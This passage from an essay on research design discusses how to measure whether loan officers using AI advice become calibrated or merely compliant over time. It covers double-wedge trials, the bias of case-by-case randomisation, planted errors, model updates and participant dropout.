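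The group sizes come from Wang and Baiocchi's formula, which minimizes the worst-case total error of the four estimates. The "never" group is the largest because three of the four effects depend on it. *Minimax designs for causal effects in temporal experiments with treatment habituation* (Basse, Ding and Toulis, 2019) gives an earlier version for problems such as customers gradually ignoring promotional emails. Wang and Baiocchi added the staggered stops, which are needed to estimate the skilling effect. A six-month trial with monthly changes would need 12 groups.

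### Why not randomise case by case?

It would be simpler to give every officer the AI on a random half of her applications and compare the two halves, but this assumes that seeing the AI on one application doesn't change how she handles the next, and under both accounts it does. Researchers randomised individual decisions in 52 of the trials that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed.

An officer who has the AI on half of her applications gets only half the exposure she would have in normal use. In Wang and Baiocchi's models, a long trial of this kind therefore picks up only half of the habituation effect. If p is the share of cases with the AI, the long-run error is:

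bias = −(1 − p) × habituation effect

Suppose the AI is right on 90% of yes-or-no cases and full use would eventually shift agreement by 15 percentage points.

| How behaviour changes | Habituation effect on accuracy | What a half-and-half trial picks up |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias: agrees more with all advice | +12 points | +6 |
| Alert fatigue: agrees less with all advice | −12 points | −6 |
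| Calibration: agrees more with right advice and less with wrong advice | +15 points | +7.5 |

The trial would underestimate the AI's usefulness in the first and third cases and overestimate it in the second. The models also depend on unassisted judgement staying the same. If it changes, the half without the AI is no longer a fair baseline either.

The error can be even larger if people respond only to advice they see often. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, discuss an experiment in Wisconsin in which a judge saw an algorithm's risk score only for even-numbered cases. They suggest that a judge who wants to treat all defendants consistently might ignore a score that is missing half the time. If she would follow the score only when it appeared in more than 60% of cases, the experiment would show that it had no effect. But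 if the court adopted the score for every case, she would follow it every time.

The double wedge avoids this bias but needs more people, because each comparison uses only some of them. In one set of Wang and Baiocchi's simulations of automation bias, the double wedge needed at least 175 people to estimate the global effect more accurately than case-by-case randomisation when full exposure raised agreement by 20 points, and at least 3,678 when it raised agreement by 5 points. The median trial in their review had 89 people making 28 decisions each. But case-by-case randomisation can't separate the habituation and skilling effects without strong assumptions about how behaviour changes, so it is a poor choice for this question even when it is more precise.

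### Similar accuracy, different judgement

Even a perfect estimate of the habituation effect wouldn't show which account is right, because accuracy can rise under either. Imagine two officers, Dina and Erik, who use an AI that is right on 90% of yes-or-no cases. At first, both accept 80% of its right advice and 50% of its wrong advice. ("Accept" here means that the final decision matches the advice.) Their accuracy is:

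0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.50) = 77%

| | Accepts right advice | Accepts wrong advice | Accuracy | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both at first | 80% | 50% | 77% | 0.84 |
| Dina after six months | 95% | 85% | 87% | 0.61 |
| Erik after six months | 90% | 25% | 88.5% | 1.96 |

Both have improved by similar amounts, but only Erik has become better at telling right advice from wrong. Dina has improved by agreeing more, which helps because the AI is usually right. If the AI's accuracy fell to 70%, Dina's would fall to 71% and Erik's to 85.5%. While the AI is right 90% of the time, though, both do worse than someone who accepts all its advice.

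A researcher who recorded only accuracy would need about 7,500 decisions from each of them to reliably detect the difference between 87% and 88.5%. If the researcher also knew which advice was wrong, about a dozen wrong recommendations to each would be enough. Yet *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that some studies measure only whether the person and the AI together beat the person alone.

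Wang and Baiocchi suggest another measure, based only on decisions that the AI changed. If people switch to the advice of a 90% accurate AI without regard to its quality, then in every 100 changed decisions they correct 90 mistakes and make 10 new ones, a net gain of 80. In the automation-bias model, experienced users change more decisions, but the net gain per 100 stays at 80. In the calibration model, it rises to about 97 if first use raises agreement by 20 points and experience then raises it by another 15 when the AI is right and lowers it by 15 when the AI is wrong. This measure depends on the assumption that nobody rejects an answer just because the AI gave it.

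### A six-month trial

No existing study combines all the tests. The patent-lawyer experiment comes fairly close. Autor planned for up to 350 lawyers to do tasks with and without AI and repeat them three months later, but did not mention planted errors in the registration.

A fuller trial could recruit loan officers from several lenders to spend part of each week on archived applications. These would be loans that the lenders made years ago, so researchers would know which borrowers repaid and the officers' decisions would affect nobody. Officers would earn a bonus for right answers. (The archive would leave out applicants whom the lenders had rejected, so the results would apply only to the kinds of borrowers they accepted.)

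The simplest version needs four groups: officers who never have the AI, officers who always have it, officers who start in month six and officers who stop in month six. Among those with the AI, the researchers would randomly vary four things:

- Track record: the AI is right on either 95% or 80% of ordinary applications.
- Feedback: officers either learn after each decision whether the borrower repaid, or never learn.
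- Framing: the AI's summaries emphasise either an applicant's strengths or the risks, using only true facts.
- Characteristic error: the AI regularly misjudges either seasonal businesses or newly opened ones.

In month six, new and experienced users would see the same test applications, some with planted errors. In month seven, the researchers would lower the better AI's accuracy to 80% for some experienced users and see whether those users accepted less of its advice. Suppose new users accept 80% of right advice and 50% of wrong advice. The table shows four possible results among experienced users who receive feedback.

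| Accept right / wrong advice | When the AI gets worse | What this would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| 90% / 25% | They accept less | Calibration, including skill at spotting errors |
| 95% / 85% | They accept less | Calibrated trust without that skill |
| 95% / 85% | They accept as much as before | Compliance |
| 60% / 30%, whatever the AI's accuracy | No change | Neither account |

In the last case, officers have come to reject more advice of every kind, even when feedback shows that the AI is right 95% of the time. They aren't complying, and their trust doesn't follow the AI's accuracy. If experienced users behaved like new ones, they may have trusted the AI too much from the start, but six months of use would not have taught them anything or made them more compliant.

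Officers without feedback might not notice that the AI had got worse, so their continued acceptance would be weaker evidence of compliance. The experiment with five short chats suggests that officers might calibrate when they get feedback and keep accepting advice when they don't. If so, the calibration account would fit workplaces that give feedback, and the compliance account would fit those that don't.

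To test framing, researchers would ask officers to judge new applications from the full files, without the AI, and to write down what else they wanted to know. Officers who had read about strengths might approve more loans than those who had read about risks. The compliance account predicts that this gap would widen between the first month and the sixth, while the calibration account predicts that it would narrow.

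The characteristic errors make the withdrawal test much more informative. If officers have absorbed the AI's habits, those whose AI misjudged seasonal businesses should still misjudge them without it, and those whose AI misjudged new businesses should do the same with new businesses. Boredom or harder applications would affect both groups alike. Officers would also state their confidence, which should match their unassisted accuracy if the calibration account is right. Researchers would test them on the day they lost the AI and again a week later. The "never" group would provide the comparison that the month-long news study and the colonoscopy study lacked.

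Officers would also rate their autonomy each month. Neither account predicts a particular score, but if the officers whose judgement had moved furthest towards their AI's slant rated themselves as autonomous as everyone else, the ratings couldn't detect that kind of influence.

This trial would have to be large. If each officer saw just one planted error, researchers would need about 170 new and 170 experienced users to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 65% in acceptance of wrong advice. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a stricter standard for new causal claims (p < 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05), which would require about 70% more people. It also notes that testing whether an effect differs between groups takes about four times as many people as testing the effect itself. Finding out whether feedback changes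 the habituation effect could therefore take over 1,300 officers even by the usual standard. A research team that can't recruit that many should probably drop the framing conditions first, since the feedback and track record conditions test most directly whether people can learn.

### Updates, refusals and dropouts

Companies update their AI systems often, and an update in month four would make it impossible to tell whether the officers or the AI had changed. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) addressed this problem by giving each student a separate ChatGPT account, fixing the model to GPT-4.5 and turning the memory feature off. Over six months, though, a fixed model becomes outdated, and one without memory can't adapt to its user as an ordinary chatbot might.

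Updates are also worth studying, because they can make a user's experience with an AI misleading. Suppose an AI is right on 90 of 100 applications and all ten mistakes concern seasonal businesses. An officer who has learned this overrides it on those ten and gets all 100 right. An update then fixes the mistakes on seasonal businesses but introduces seven elsewhere, so the AI is now right on 93. If she keeps overriding it on seasonal businesses and accepting everything else, she will get only 83 right. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) demonstrated this problem in experiments with an abstract game, in which a more accurate AI could leave the team worse off.

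*Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research in which users often kept trusting a system after an update made it worse. It also cites evidence that telling people about an update can help repair trust after failures. Researchers could therefore schedule the change in month seven and announce it to a random half of the officers.

People assigned to work without AI may use it anyway. In the experiment reported in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), 31% of the control group left the page during the task. The researchers estimated from pasted chatbot text and sudden jumps in word count that 13% of the control group had used outside AI. Some people who were offered AI didn't use it, so the rates of use in the two groups differed by only about 70 percentage points. A true effect of 15 points would then look like one of about 10.5, and researchers would need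 twice as many people to detect it. The problem would probably be worse over six months. Many officers would also have used chatbots before the trial, so the "never" group would include many people who had stopped using them.

Others may refuse to work without AI. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had this problem in a study of 57 experienced software developers. The developers submitted their own tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and one developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably contributed. Assigning fixed tasks, as in the lending trial, would stop people from holding tasks back. But randomising people instead of tasks might lead more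 of them to refuse to take part, and those who refused would be the people keenest to use AI.

Dropout can change a group's average even if nobody's behaviour changes. Suppose half of the officers accept 70% of wrong advice and the other half, the sceptics, accept 30%, for an average of 50%. If half of the sceptics quit, the average among the remaining officers rises to 57%, which looks like growing compliance.

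Studies that last a year can lose many participants. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), researchers surveyed 1,182 users of the chatbot service Character.AI, and only 37% responded again about a year later. Of the 439 who returned, 108 no longer used chatbots. The researchers kept these people in the main analysis and corrected statistically for those who didn't return, but such corrections depend on assumptions about why people left.

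Shorter trials keep more of their participants. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,400 people, in which 84% of those with an AI completed all 12 sessions. In the group without AI, 90% finished, but they had only two surveys to complete. The control group should do as much work as the other groups, so that people in each have similar reasons to quit. Researchers should also keep testing people who stop using the AI, and analyse everyone in the group they were first assigned to.

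Officers may also influence each other. If a long-time user tells a new colleague that the AI is hopeless on seasonal businesses, the colleague no longer approaches it as a first-time user would. Wang and Baiocchi suggest assigning everyone at a site to the same schedule in such cases, which again requires more people.

### Planting errors without changing the result

Planting errors changes the AI's track record. An officer who sees 200 recommendations in six months from an AI that is right 95% of the time will see about ten wrong ones. Two planted errors a month would more than double that number, so the trial above might use only one per officer. The trial could then measure how much each group had changed, but it couldn't identify which officers had changed.

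Planted errors can also make people more alert. People are worse at finding things when they are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes experiments in which people detected a smaller share of targets when 2% of images contained one than when 50% did. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls in displays, only 10% of which contained a T. For about half of the students, the researchers mixed 50 extra displays, each containing a T, into one block of 250 ordinary ones. These students then found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays. Later experiments suggested that the extra displays helped by making Ts seem more common, and that they helped only with targets that closely resembled the planted ones.

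Searching for letters isn't the same as judging advice, but the result suggests that a trial with many planted errors would underestimate compliance in ordinary work. Researchers could check by planting one error for some officers and six for others. If the officers given six caught a larger share, the results from those given one would be a better guide to ordinary work.

Airports already plant test items in real work. Many countries require them to use threat image projection, which inserts a picture of a gun or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 professional screeners to rate 600 of these images. They judged that 34% had visible flaws or showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners who recognise the fakes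 may learn to look for flaws in the picture instead of weapons. To avoid this in a lending trial, researchers could reuse mistakes the same AI had made on other applications. They could also ask loan officers afterwards which recommendations they had suspected of being planted.

In live lending, a planted error could deny an applicant a loan or leave her with one she can't repay. Airports limit the risk by telling the screener immediately that the threat was a test. A lender could likewise tell the loan officer before a decision took effect, but this would give the officer feedback, so researchers couldn't use the method in groups meant to receive none. It would also be unethical to assess real applicants with a deliberately worse AI or a summary that hid their strengths. Using archived applications avoids these problems but is somewhat less realistic.

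Using archived cases doesn't remove every risk, because loan officers might carry a bias from them into their real work. Researchers would have to monitor the officers' real decisions, tell them afterwards what the AI had got wrong, and check that they had unlearned it. Before the trial, officers should agree to see some deliberately wrong recommendations, although knowing this may make them more careful. Their employers shouldn't see individual results, because officers who feared being made to retrain would have a reason to check the AI that they wouldn't have in ordinary work. Many European airports already require retraining for screeners who miss too many planted threats.
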